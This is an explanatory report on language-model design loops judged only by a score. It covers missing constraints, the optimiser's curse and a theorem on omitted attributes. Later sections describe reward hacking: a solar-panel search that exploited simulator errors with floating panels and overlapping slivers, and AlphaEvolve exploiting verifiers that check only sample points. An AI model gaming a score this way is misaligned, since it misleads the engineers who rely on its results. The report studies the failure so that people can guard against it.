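# Engineering designs proposed by language models and judged only by a score: safety and reliability risks

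## How does a language model design something when only a score judges it?

In design optimisation, a computer searches for a good design. One program predicts how a proposed design would perform, and a search method picks the next design to try. Engineers have worked this way since at least the 1960s. Since about 2023, researchers have been using large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to pick the next design. The model reads the problem in ordinary words, writes a design, reads the results and writes another.

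The *design loop* is this repeated cycle of proposing, rating and proposing again. The *scoring function* is the program that gives each design a number, usually by running a simulator and applying penalties. A *constraint* is a condition a design must meet to be acceptable. For example, a bridge must not buckle, however cheap it is. A design is *feasible* if it meets every constraint that the loop checks, so an engineer learns little from the word until she knows which constraints those are. A *missing constraint* is a condition the real system must meet but the scoring function does not check.

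Design loops of this kind have already been used on a fair range of hardware. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model reshaping a magnesium stent, and cites earlier work on trusses, electric motors, car bodies and a gas-turbine blade.

### One loop from end to end

*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) describes a simple loop for choosing the energy equipment for an office building in Naples. The goal is to supply electricity, heating, cooling and hot water for 25 years at the lowest cost. The options are solar panels, a wind turbine, a gas unit that produces both heat and electricity, solar-thermal collectors, a boiler, a battery and a heat pump that can also cool. The building always has a grid connection.

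The language model works inside Claude Code, a tool that lets it read and edit files and run commands. One file contains instructions. Another lists prices, efficiencies and lifetimes, with no advice about which technologies are good. A third contains the design, which has seven on/off switches (one per technology) and 18 adjustable values such as panel area, battery capacity and boiler efficiency. In each round the model reads the record of earlier attempts, writes down the change it plans and the effect it expects, edits one to three related settings, and starts the simulator.

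The simulator takes the weather and demand for all 8,784 hours of 2024 and works out the cheapest way to run the chosen equipment through that year. Then it computes the score, the net present cost:

$$\text{NPC} = \text{investment} - \text{resale value} + \text{fixed upkeep} + 15.62 \times \text{yearly running cost}$$

All terms are in today's money. The factor 15.62 is what 25 yearly payments of one euro are worth today at a 4% discount rate. Running cost includes a penalty of 1,000 euros for each kilowatt-hour of demand the equipment fails to meet, so missing one kilowatt-hour a year adds about 15,600 euros to the score. The starting design, a single 500 kW heat pump, falls so far short of demand that its cost including the penalty is about 977 million euros.

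Two scripts that the model cannot control run automatically around every command. The first checks the design file before a simulation starts and blocks the run if any value is outside its permitted range or no heat source is on. After the simulation, the second script rejects any design that leaves more than a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour unserved over the year, and it keeps a new design only if the cost is lower than the best so far. Otherwise it restores the previous file using git, a version-control system.

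Other rules exist only in the written instructions, which forbid the model to open or alter the simulator or the cost figures, but nothing technical prevents it from doing so. Buonanno and colleagues checked the session records afterwards and found that no run had broken these rules.

*Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, with language models laying out particle detectors. The prompt states the budget and the permitted component sizes, and the model returns a complete layout. Before scoring the layout, a script repairs it by removing overlaps, snapping sizes to permitted values and cutting whatever exceeds the budget. The paper reports that without this step, the loop would waste most of its evaluations on invalid designs. A repair script may therefore be partly responsible when a loop produces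 feasible designs.

### What the search achieved

All three Claude models that Buonanno and colleagues tried found the same best design, with a 25-year cost of 3.53 million euros. Each run had 50 simulations. The runs that came within 1% of that cost took a median of 18 simulations to do so with Opus 5.5, 20.5 with Sonnet 5.5 and 27.5 with Haiku 5.5. Two of the ten Sonnet runs never came within 1%.

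The comparison methods had 300 simulations per run. Random search never came within 1%, and neither did a Bayesian optimiser, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next trial. The third method, an evolution strategy, makes random changes under the same keep-or-revert rule as the language model. It came within 1% in five of ten runs, after a median of 192 simulations.

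In final quality the methods hardly differ. The best evolution-strategy design costs about 8,000 euros more over 25 years, and Buonanno and colleagues call such gaps small next to the uncertainty in their own modelling assumptions. The language models' advantage is in the number of simulations, and since the acceptance rule was the same, it must come from the choice of moves. The models changed related things together, such as the solar panels and the inverter that serves them. They also read the cost breakdown, which the other methods ignore. (A simulation here takes seven seconds, so the saving is worth little in money. It would be worth a lot if each one took hours.)

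The model's written reasons make the search easy to follow, but they can be wrong. In one of the failed Sonnet runs, a 750 kW heat pump with no other heat source left 2.3 kWh of cooling unserved over the whole year. The model concluded that "800 kW is the minimum heat pump size" and never tested a smaller one again. The shortfall occurred because hot water and cooling competed for the heat pump in the same hours. Once solar collectors supplied some of the hot water, 700 kW was enough. The model declared the search complete with a design about 136,000 euros above the best one.

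### What the score covers

The designs from this loop are feasible in the sense that they stay within the permitted ranges and meet all demand in one simulated year, but a real building would have to meet many more requirements.

| Matter | What the loop checks | What a real building would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Supply in every hour of 2024 | Capacity for hotter, colder and busier years |
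| Solar panels | At most 2,000 m² | A roof of that size that can carry them |
| Heat pump | Output within its rating, at fixed efficiency | Enough output at the day's outdoor temperature |
| Grid connection | Nothing; it always works | A plan for outages |
| Breakdowns | Nothing; equipment never fails | Some backup for heating and cooling |
| Battery | Limits on capacity and power | Safe siting and fire protection |
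| Carbon emissions | Records them, leaves them out of the score | Compliance with any limit that applies |

Some of these gaps shaped the winning design. Its panel area is 2,000 m², the largest value allowed, and Buonanno and colleagues note that an explicit roof-area constraint would change the result. Every efficiency is also at its maximum, because higher efficiency adds no cost in this model.

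The heat pump is the only machine in the model that can cool, and the best design has one of 700 kW. Peak cooling demand is 664 kW, and sizes come in steps of 50 kW, so the next size down would fail. The 700 kW pump leaves about 5% to spare on the hottest afternoon of one particular year. The 664 kW is itself an estimate, because the building's data give only total electricity use, which Buonanno and colleagues divided among cooling, heating and other uses by assumed fractions. An engineer sizing a real plant might well accept 700 kW, but she would first want to know how small the margin is and how the demand was estimated, which the score doesn't show.

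*Vibe Building* (2026), which describes a language-model system for structural design, points out that practitioners check several codes and performance levels in parallel, so ordinary building practice does not rely on a single number.

### Writing the whole problem down instead

In classical optimisation, the engineer writes the quantity to minimise as a function $f(x)$ of the design $x$ and each constraint as an inequality $c_j(x) \le 0$, then uses a solver to search for the $x$ that minimises $f(x)$ while satisfying every constraint. If the engineer leaves nothing out, this is a *formal specification*, a complete statement of what a system must do, written in mathematics precise enough to use in a proof or a solver.

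This work lets a solver prove that a design is the best one possible. Suppose every relationship is linear and some choices are whole numbers (install the boiler or don't). The solver tracks the cost of the best design found so far and a proven lower bound, which is a cost that no permitted design can beat. When the two meet, no cheaper design exists. All ten Opus runs in AutoEnergyDesign ended at the same design, which is decent evidence that it is the best one available, but AutoEnergyDesign has no lower bound to prove it.

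Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* that exact methods offer guarantees but can require prohibitive computing time on large problems. Buonanno and colleagues acknowledge that, where a linear formulation exists, an exact solver offers assurances that their agent does not. They do not claim that an exact solver would have failed on the Naples building.

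The certificate covers only the problem as written. If an engineer leaves out the limit on roof space, the provably cheapest design may not fit on the roof. But a formal problem statement does list the constraints where someone else can read them. In AutoEnergyDesign, the constraints are spread across a table of ranges, a checking script, the simulator's equations and prose instructions, so a reviewer looking for a missing one has to read all four.

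As a middle course, the language model can translate the request into a formal specification and leave the search to an external solver. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) compares this with direct search by the model and finds that using a solver is easier to audit, while direct search has more future potential.

Engineers accept the looser method partly because they often already own a simulator that took years to build and that nobody can rewrite as a list of inequalities. It may contain tables of measured performance or irregular curves. Design choices are also often discrete, and each combination of equipment has its own set of sizes to search. Experts may also have knowledge that is hard to write as mathematics, such as a rule of thumb about which technologies work well together. A language model can use that rule when it is written as a sentence,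 and it also has general engineering knowledge from its training. When Buonanno and colleagues withheld the file of prices and efficiencies, Opus 5.5 still reached the best design in eight runs of ten.

Better final designs are a weaker reason to use language models. Zoccheddu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error on the same score, produced stronger detectors than the language models did. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) describes a comparison on tuning machine-learning programs in which classical methods consistently beat language models when the set of adjustable values was fixed. The gap narrowed a lot when the models could rewrite the program's code. The Naples result favors language models, but it covers only one building. Language models seem to reduce the simulations and formal writing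 needed for some problems, but their answer may not be the best one.

### From mathematics to machinery

The method comes from mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), introduced FunSearch, which paired a language model with an "evaluate" function. The model rewrote a short piece of code, the function scored what the code produced, and the best versions went into the next prompt. FunSearch took about a million samples per problem, and its results included a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any known before. Its successor, announced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), edits whole programs, and a scheduling rule it found recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch later reduced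 the method to four steps (change the code, test it, keep or discard the change, repeat), and AutoEnergyDesign adopted that version. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in chip design and in calculations for electricity grids.

A computer can check every triple among 512 points, and if no three are in a line, the set meets the mathematicians' full requirement. A heating plant design is instead scored using a model of the plant, so the score depends on what somebody chose to include in that model.

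### What a high score is evidence of

*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) describes the difficulty in general terms. The engineer wants the design $a$ with the lowest true cost $J(a)$ among those that truly meet the requirements. The loop observes neither the true cost nor whether the requirements are met, only feedback $F(a)$ from tests or a simulator, which is a proxy for both. A design can therefore do well on $F$ and still violate the requirements, or have a higher true cost, once someone builds it. The paper is about computing systems, but its argument does not depend on that subject.

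The assurance problem is that a high score is evidence only about what the score measures. Running more simulations does not help, because each one measures the same things again.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Verification* means checking that a design meets its written requirements, or in NASA's words, that "the product was done right." *Validation* means checking that the written requirements and models match what the real system needs, or that "the right product was done." The scripts around AutoEnergyDesign automatically do a modest amount of verification on every round. Checking whether a fixed heat-pump efficiency and 2024 weather are good enough for this building is validation, which has to come from outside the loop.

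Optimisation researchers knew about unwritten conditions long before language models. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, define a hidden constraint as one "not explicitly known to the solver", and list "Forgotten" as another name for it. They trace the term to a 1967 study of condenser design. After computing each design, the engineers had to confirm that its Reynolds number, which describes how a fluid flows, was high enough for their equations to apply. Hidden constraints are usually discovered when the simulation crashes. With many missing constraints, however, the simulator runs to the end and returns an ordinary number. It would do so for a design that puts 2,000 m² of panels on a building with only 1,000 m² of roof.

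The first scoring function is rarely the right one, even for problems much better defined than designing a heating plant. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually set up a problem for AlphaEvolve in a few hours, but they encountered cases of reward hacking, where a solution scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which describes how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it led to valid solutions.

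## What does optimisation do to a requirement the score omits?

Formally, the engineer must minimise an objective $f(x)$ subject to $m$ constraints, $c_1(x) \le 0$ to $c_m(x) \le 0$. Suppose the scoring function checks only the first $k$ of them.

Any design that meets all $m$ constraints also meets the first $k$. So the loop chooses from a larger set, which contains every acceptable design and usually some unacceptable ones. The best acceptable design is still in there, which means the lowest cost in the larger set can't be higher than the lowest cost in the smaller one:

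$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k \le 0} f(x) \;\le\; \min_{c_1,\dots,c_m \le 0} f(x)$$

The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) also states that removing constraints enlarges the feasible region, so the best value either improves or stays the same. If the search finds the best design, forgetting a constraint therefore never makes the result look worse. A surprisingly cheap design may come from a good search or from a forgotten requirement, and an engineer can't tell which from the score alone.

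### A column that is too thin

A steel column 3 m long has to carry 100 kN, about the weight of ten tonnes. Both ends are pinned, meaning free to rotate. The stress in the steel must not exceed 150 MPa, and the engineer wants the lightest solid round bar that will do.

If the score checks only stress, the bar needs a cross-section of 100,000 N ÷ 150 N/mm² = 667 mm², which is a diameter of 29 mm. At a density of 7,850 kg per cubic metre, the bar weighs 15.7 kg.

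But a long thin bar under compression bows sideways and collapses long before the steel crushes. Engineers call this buckling, and Euler's formula gives the load at which it happens:

$$F_{\text{cr}} = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{L^2}$$

Here $L$ is the length, $E$ is the stiffness of the material (200 GPa for steel) and $I$ is the second moment of area, which is larger when the material lies farther from the centre line. For a solid round bar of diameter $d$, $I = \pi d^4/64$. The 29 mm bar has $I \approx 35{,}400$ mm⁴, so it buckles at about 7.8 kN, less than a tenth of its load.

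When the score includes buckling, the bar needs a diameter of 55 mm and weighs 56.4 kg, about 3.6 times as much as the bar designed without that constraint. A loop that omits buckling would correctly report that the lighter bar weighs 72% less, but that bar would buckle in use.

The dimensions are not unusual. *Lightweight column*, a teaching page by an engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives similar calculations for a 2 m column with fixed ends. Its steel bar must weigh 3.1 kg to avoid crushing and 12.5 kg to avoid buckling. Buckling also determines the size of the solid aluminium and wooden versions.

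### What a violation appears to be worth

In the 55 mm column, the buckling constraint is an *active constraint*, meaning that the best design meets it exactly. The stress limit is inactive because the stress is only 42 MPa. Deleting the stress limit from this problem would leave the column unchanged, but deleting the buckling constraint would let the optimiser shrink the column until the stress reached its limit.

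Each constraint has a number attached, its Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best cost falls as the constraint loosens. An inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero. For a solid bar sized by buckling, mass grows with the square root of the required load, so at 100 kN the multiplier is

$$\frac{dm}{dF} = \frac{m}{2F} = \frac{56.4 \text{ kg}}{2 \times 100 \text{ kN}} \approx 0.28 \text{ kg per kN}.$$

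A column 1 kN short of the required strength looks better because it is 0.28 kg lighter. *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains that multipliers measure how strongly each constraint drives the design. When the score omits a constraint, that constraint's multiplier is also the apparent improvement in the score from starting to violate it.

According to the chapter, multipliers are accurate only for small changes. In the column example, the multiplier of 0.28 kg per kN predicts that lowering the buckling strength from 100 kN to 7.8 kN saves 26 kg, but the actual saving is 41 kg. This error can matter when a scoring function handles a constraint by adding a penalty. Suppose the score adds 0.3 kg for every kilonewton of missing buckling strength. That is more than the multiplier, so small violations worsen the score. But the 29 mm bar, which is 92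 kN short, gets a penalty of only 27.7 kg, and its total of 43.4 kg is much better than the sound bar's 56.4 kg. A search that made only small changes to the sound bar would never find this better score, but one that tried a much thinner bar would find it immediately. The penalty has to exceed about 0.44 kg per kN for the sound bar to score better.

AutoEnergyDesign avoids this problem for unmet demand, because its script rejects such designs outright. That works only for constraints somebody has written down.

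### A tube with the same score

A hollow tube solves the buckling problem without adding mass, because moving the same steel outward raises $I$. For a thin tube with cross-sectional area $A$ and radius $r$, measured to the middle of the wall, $I \approx A r^2/2$. With the original 667 mm² of steel, a radius of 37 mm is just enough to carry 100 kN. The wall is then 2.9 mm thick, and the mass is back to 15.7 kg.

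The formula has no upper limit on $r$. A wider tube made from the same amount of steel has a thinner wall, and Euler's formula gives it a still higher buckling load. But a very thin wall crumples locally, like a drinks can under a foot. The classical formula for a perfect cylinder gives a crumpling stress of about $0.6\,E t/r$, where $t$ is the wall thickness, and real tubes with small dents crumple at lower stresses.

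| Column | Mass | Overall buckling load by Euler's formula | Does the wall hold at 100 kN? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid bar, 29 mm | 15.7 kg | 7.8 kN | Not applicable |
| Solid bar, 55 mm | 56.4 kg | 100 kN | Not applicable |
| Tube, 74 mm wide, 2.9 mm wall | 15.7 kg | 100 kN | Yes |
| Tube, 100 mm wide, 2.1 mm wall | 15.7 kg | 183 kN | Yes |
| Tube, 1,000 mm wide, 0.2 mm wall | 15.7 kg | About 18,300 kN | No; it crumples at about 34 kN or less |

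All three tubes have the same mass and stress, and all meet the overall buckling constraint. If the score includes only mass and those two checks, the tubes tie and the loop may return any of them. A score that also rewarded spare overall buckling capacity would do worse, because it would pick the metre-wide tube, whose wall is almost as thin as foil.

With the solid bar, omitting a requirement greatly improved the score, which might have made somebody suspicious. Here the lowest mass is 15.7 kg with or without the wall constraint, so even an engineer who knew the correct minimum mass to the nearest gram couldn't tell from the score that the design was unsafe.

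Adding a check for wall buckling isn't quite enough if the score treats wall buckling and overall buckling as separate. Mauch (1966), in *Optimum Design of Columns Supported by Tension Ties*, found that a simple thin-walled column reaches its highest stress, and so its lowest weight, when the two occur at the same load. A score that ignores their interaction can overstate the strength of such a column. Knutsson and Nabavi (2026) found that this interaction cut the ultimate load of round hollow steel columns by 8% compared with columns of nearly identical geometry that buckled only locally. In the example above, an engineer can avoid the interaction by choosing the 100 mm tube, which uses no extra steel, but the score doesn't favour that choice.

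### What the monotonicity principle catches

Papalambros and Wilde write in *Model Boundedness* that when modelling an optimisation problem, "the easiest and most common mistake is to leave something out." They catch such mistakes before computing anything by using monotonicity analysis, which looks only at whether each quantity rises or falls as each variable increases.

The first principle of monotonicity analysis applies to any properly posed problem that minimises an objective. If the objective always rises as a variable rises, at least one active constraint must bound that variable from below. If the objective always falls as the variable rises, an active constraint must bound it from above. Otherwise there would be no best design, because the search could always find a better one.

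*Activity Analysis* (Williams and Cagan, 1994) works through Wilde's example of a hydraulic cylinder. The cylinder must push with a minimum force, using fluid below a maximum pressure. Its wall must have a minimum thickness, and the stress in the wall must stay under a limit. The goal is to minimise the inside diameter plus twice the wall thickness, as a stand-in for weight. Both dimensions raise the weight, so some requirement must keep each from shrinking further. Only the force requirement can do that for the diameter, so it must be active. For the wall, either the minimum thickness or the stress limit must be active, and none of this reasoning requires numbers.

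If the engineer forgets to include the force requirement, the optimiser shrinks the cylinder's diameter to zero. Omissions of this kind are fairly safe because the result is absurd and nobody will build it. *Engineering Design Optimization* describes a similar case, in which a structure has no lower bound on thickness and the optimiser selects negative sizes because they give negative weight.

A range limit can hide the absurdity. In the Naples design, only the 2,000 m² limit in the range table stopped the solar panel area from growing. The textbook advises designers to reconsider the reasoning behind a bound whenever the best design ends up on it. This advice is mostly aimed at bounds that are too tight, but it would also catch one that is too loose, as the 2,000 m² limit would be if the roof were smaller than that.

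The column passes monotonicity analysis, though, because mass rises with diameter and the stress limit sets a minimum diameter. With stress as the only constraint, the problem is properly posed and has a sensible-looking answer of 29 mm. The analysis finds variables that no constraint bounds, but it can't detect that a bounding constraint is too weak. Papalambros and Wilde advise caution because their arguments assume that a best solution exists.

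### Choosing the best score from many

So far, this report has assumed that whatever the simulator computes is correct. Real simulators make errors, and the design with the best score tends to be one whose error was favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any one design average to zero.

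Suppose several designs are equally good, and each score equals the design's true merit plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The design with the most favourable error wins. On average, its score overstates its merit by $0.85s$ with three candidates, $1.54s$ with ten, about $1.7s$ with 15 and about $2.7s$ with 200.

The proof doesn't depend on the bell shape or on the designs being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in a few lines. Write $v_i$ for the true merit of design $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for its score. Let $w$ be the design with the best score and $b$ the design that is truly best. Then

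$$\tilde v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \tilde v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b.$$

The left step holds because no design has higher true merit than $b$, and the right step holds because no design has a higher score than $w$. The last term averages to zero because the score of any fixed design is unbiased. So on average the winner's score is at least as high as its merit, and usually higher.

Choosing the design with the best score reduces safety margins, because the winning score tends to be an overestimate. Suppose the errors in a simulator's strength estimates have a standard deviation of 5%, and an optimisation loop picks the strongest-looking of several equally strong designs. On average, the winner is about 9% weaker than its score suggests with 15 candidates, and nearly 14% weaker with 200. If an engineer had set a 10% margin by testing the simulator on a few ordinary designs, the average error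 with 200 candidates would exceed that margin, even if the score included every constraint.

Those figures are close to a worst case for unbiased errors, because the designs are equally good and the choice is entirely luck. When designs really differ, the best one is often chosen because it is better. For three designs whose true merits are $s$ apart, Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, raised the overestimate from $0.22s$ to $0.54s$. The search still picks the best design 73% of the time in that case, so the choice may be good even when its score is too high.

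Shared errors also weaken the effect. If the simulator assumes the wrong gas price, many of the Naples designs are wrong in the same direction and the ranking changes less. Candidates in a design loop are often small variations on each other, so their errors are probably quite similar, and there are fewer independent chances to be lucky than there are simulations. But most simulators always return the same answer for the same design, so running the winner again in the same simulator reproduces its error exactly, which may look like confirmation.

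Smith and Winkler propose correcting each score by combining it with a prior estimate of how good such designs usually are. This removes the bias if the probabilities are correct. Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from, which seems a fair question for a kind of design that nobody has built before.

A missing constraint acts like an error in the score that is zero for sound designs and strongly favourable for unsound ones. Because this error is biased, the reassuring parts of Smith and Winkler's analysis do not apply. When an unsound design has a large false advantage, separation between the candidates makes the search more likely to choose it.

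### A theorem about omitted attributes

How bad can it get if a search continues for long enough? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer this for a simplified world. The state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person values, such as, for a building, comfort, backup equipment and room for repairs. The model rests on these assumptions:

- The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
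- All attributes draw on shared resources. A state is possible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$.
- The score is continuous, rises with each attribute it includes, and includes fewer than $L$ of them.
- The search changes the world gradually and eventually gets the score as high as it can go, or as close to that as anyone likes.

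Under these assumptions, if the search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources, which the search could use to improve an attribute the score includes. That would raise the score, so the state could not have been final.

In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any incomplete score and any utility level $u$, however low, the search ends with the person's utility no higher than $u$, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any search algorithm. The theorem needs a further condition, that for every utility level the set of possible states with at least that utility is compact (closed and limited in size). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.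 The condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less extra value for the resources it uses and a few technical requirements are met. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness the guarantee of harm fails for some scores.

In one illustration, a system ranks online content that has four valued attributes, but the score includes only two of them. Whichever two are included, utility rises at first and then falls below where it started. An observer could easily mistake the early rise for proof that the score is good.

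Engineering fits the model only partly. Backup cooling fits well because it costs money and equipment never fails in the Naples simulator, so a spare heat pump could only worsen the score. But some safety features cost nothing, such as putting a battery in a different corner, and optimising the score gives no reason to remove or include them. Others can't fall below a minimum, because the boilers on sale already come with safety valves. Physical attributes are also linked. In the solid column, the stress limit keeps the buckling strength at 7.8 kN, though nobody intended it to. And a loop that stops after 50 simulations may never get near the end point in the theorem. The theorem gives good reason to expect omitted features to erode when they compete with scored ones for money or material, but it doesn't predict how far they will erode in a particular project.

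### When an omission does no harm

A missing constraint is harmless if the design the loop returns meets it anyway. For example, with the numbers Williams and Cagan used for the hydraulic cylinder, the wall is as thin as allowed and the stress in it is only about 38% of the limit. A loop without the stress limit would return the same cylinder.

The incomplete loop is harmless at the original required force of 1,000 pounds. If that force rose above about 7,100 pounds, with the same pressure and minimum thickness, the stress limit would become active and the loop would return an overstressed wall. The tube in *Lightweight column* is similar. The page doesn't include a check for whether the wall will crumple, which is harmless only because somebody fixed the outer radius at 25 mm, and that keeps the wall thick. The missing check would start to matter if the radius could vary.

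Whether a constraint is active can also depend on where the search ends up. Wächter's lecture slides on nonlinear optimisation show a problem with two local minima (designs that no small change can improve), where the same constraint is inactive at one and active at the other. So checking that a constraint was inactive for last year's design doesn't establish that it will be inactive for the next one. *Engineering Design Optimization* says that it is difficult to know in advance which constraints will be active. *Constrained Optimization*, a text on structural design, notes that several limits on sizes, stresses and displacements are typically active at the minimum, so a limit omitted from a structure's score could well be one of them.

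The other protection is to stay close to a proven design. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the search holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the score reflects how the person values the rest, any gain in the score is a real gain. An engineer can do part of this by letting the loop change pump sizes in an existing plant while keeping its layout, backup equipment and fire separation fixed. Doing all of it is difficult because she also has to hold fixed attributes she hasn't thought of.

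A weaker result allows the omitted attributes to change. Within some neighbourhood of the starting state, any improvement in the score is a real improvement, provided that the score includes the attributes that bring the most utility per unit of resource at that point and that the search wastes nothing. The theorem gives no practical way to measure this neighbourhood for a real plant. Once the search leaves it, someone has to stop the search or revise the score. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares incomplete objectives to contracts that the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more.

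The usual keep-or-revert loop provides no such protection by itself. Each round starts from the best design so far, so small changes can add up to a design very different from the original. AutoEnergyDesign limits each round to three settings, but this does not limit the total change over many rounds. To stay near a proven design, an engineer would have to start from one and cap the total change from it.

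## When does the search exploit errors in the simulator?

The optimiser's curse comes from errors that fall on designs at random. Other simulator errors depend on the design. For example, a simulator might be accurate for ordinary panels but wrong for very thin ones. If a candidate scores well because of such an error, the design loop builds its next candidates from that one, and the error grows from round to round. This is reward hacking, and selection by score is enough to produce it even if the language model has no intention to cheat.

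Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) describe a search that exploited simulator errors in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They used a language model to search for a better solar collector for a flat roof, and the first designs to score highly were structures that could not exist.

### The task and the simulator

At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, the sun is so low that a solar panel lying flat on a roof catches only about a third of the light it would catch if it faced the sun. Upright panels catch more in the morning and evening, but they also shade one another. Bernardi, Ferralis and colleagues (2011), in *Solar Energy Generation in Three Dimensions*, built a small cube, open at the top and covered in solar cells, that produced nearly twice as much energy as a flat panel on a June day.

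Brenner and colleagues gave that paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent, which found the original simulator online, got it running and reproduced the main results. It also found several small errors in the optics, which the researchers corrected. For the search, they used ERA, a system in which a language model reads an earlier program and its score, then writes a modified version. Each program outputs a list of triangles, each representing a solar panel.

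The simulator divides every panel into small cells and moves the sun across the sky of 21 June 2011 in six-minute steps. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the line crosses another panel, the cell is in shade.
2. It calculates how much light the sunlit cells absorb, which depends on the angle of the light.
3. It follows the reflected light to the next panel and counts what that panel absorbs.

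The score is the total energy for the day.

### Panels that floated, strayed or vanished

The first search found designs that scored about four times as high as a flat panel. Some of their panels hung in mid-air near the top of the permitted space, and light passed underneath them. The simulator models light but not gravity, so designs lost no points for floating panels.

Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a connectivity check. The check starts with the panels that touch the ground, then repeatedly adds every panel that shares a corner with one already included, until there are none left to add. Any panel not included is floating, and a structure with a floating panel receives a large penalty.

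Other designs placed panels outside the permitted box, where nothing shaded them. The scoring function now returns zero if any corner lies outside.

With floating blocked, the search again found high scores, this time from slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. When the gap between two panels was small enough, an arithmetic error in the simulator let light pass through the upper one, so both panels got credit for the same sunlight. Brenner and colleagues added a penalty for overlaps.

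Georgiev and colleagues describe a closely related exploit in mathematics, in which AlphaEvolve took advantage of verifiers that checked a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at separate points. A function can pass that check and still be negative between the points.

One precaution is to score the winning design again on a finer grid. Bernardi and colleagues used 100 sample points per panel while optimising and 10,000 to re-examine the best structures. That would catch a design that scores well only because of the gaps between sample points. It would probably not have caught the slivers, because extra lines towards the sun don't help if the simulator fails to detect when a line hits a panel.

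Brenner and colleagues made these repairs a regular step in the search. ERA proposes structures and the simulator scores them. Antigravity and a human expert then check the results for violations of physics, Antigravity patches the simulator or the scoring function, and the search restarts.

### More sunlight than there was

It is possible to tell that the first scores were wrong without looking at a single design. A structure inside a box can't absorb more direct sunlight than enters the box. If the box has a square base of width $s$ and a height $h$, and its sides face the compass points, the power entering it is

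$$P = I\left[s^2\cos\theta + s\,h\,\sin\theta\,\bigl(|\sin\phi| + |\cos\phi|\bigr)\right]$$

where $I$ is the intensity of the sunlight, $\theta$ is the sun's angle from the vertical and $\phi$ is its compass bearing. The first term is the light that comes through the top, and the second is the light that comes through the sides.

Adding this up over 21 June, with the paper's sunlight formula and 12% cell efficiency, gives a maximum output for a cube-shaped box of about 2.6 times that of a flat panel covering the base. If the reported factor of four is relative to the same flat panel, no structure in the box could have achieved it, even one with floating panels, because they would still need light to reach them.

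So the simulator was probably also counting some sunlight twice in the first designs, or the designs were collecting it from outside the box. The connectivity check removed the part that looked absurd but, if this reading is right, left in place an optical error that the next search could exploit.

### What remained after the patches

| Structure | Panel area allowed (flat panel = 1) | Energy on 21 June (mWh) | Multiple of flat panel |
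|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012 | 1.00 |
| "High Table": two walls and a roof | 3 | 2,012 | 1.99 |
| Open cube from the earlier work | 5 | 2,265 | 2.24 |
| Cavity facing south, with a central fin | 5 | 2,331 | 2.30 |
| "Tilted Waffle" | 20 | 2,314 | 2.29 |
| All direct sunlight entering a cube-shaped box | No limit | About 2,620 | About 2.6 |

The best new design produces 2.9% more energy than the open cube when both have the same panel area. Brenner and colleagues call the cube human-designed, but Bernardi and colleagues report that a genetic algorithm produced its shape.

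The gain is small because the cube is already close to the upper limit. Every ray that enters the box hits the cube, so little is lost except reflected light. Even a structure that absorbed all the light would collect only about 16% more energy. The High Table may be more useful, since it collects 89% as much energy as the cube with 60% of the panel area.

The Tilted Waffle was allowed four times as much panel area as the cavity but produced slightly less. Loosening a constraint can't make the best possible design worse, so the search must have missed a better design. Brenner and colleagues instead take the result as a hint of a physical limit.

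The 2.9% difference may not be real, because it is well within the simulator's error and nobody has reported measurements of the cavity. Bernardi and colleagues compared their simulator's predictions with measurements. It predicted 2.27 watt-hours for the cube and 1.01 for the flat panel, and they measured 2.25 and 1.22. The cube therefore beat the flat panel by a factor of 2.25 in simulation but only 1.84 in measurement. They attribute the close match for the cube to errors cancelling out, and describe discrepancies of 5–15% as not uncommon. Errors that two similar boxes share would partly cancel in a comparison between them.

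"Equal panel area" is also ambiguous. Bernardi and colleagues made their cube from nine cells, because its four walls had cells on both faces. Brenner and colleagues count five areas, yet their energy for the cube matches the older simulation. They seem to count each wall once even if both of its faces collect light, although someone buying the cells would count both faces.

### Two height limits

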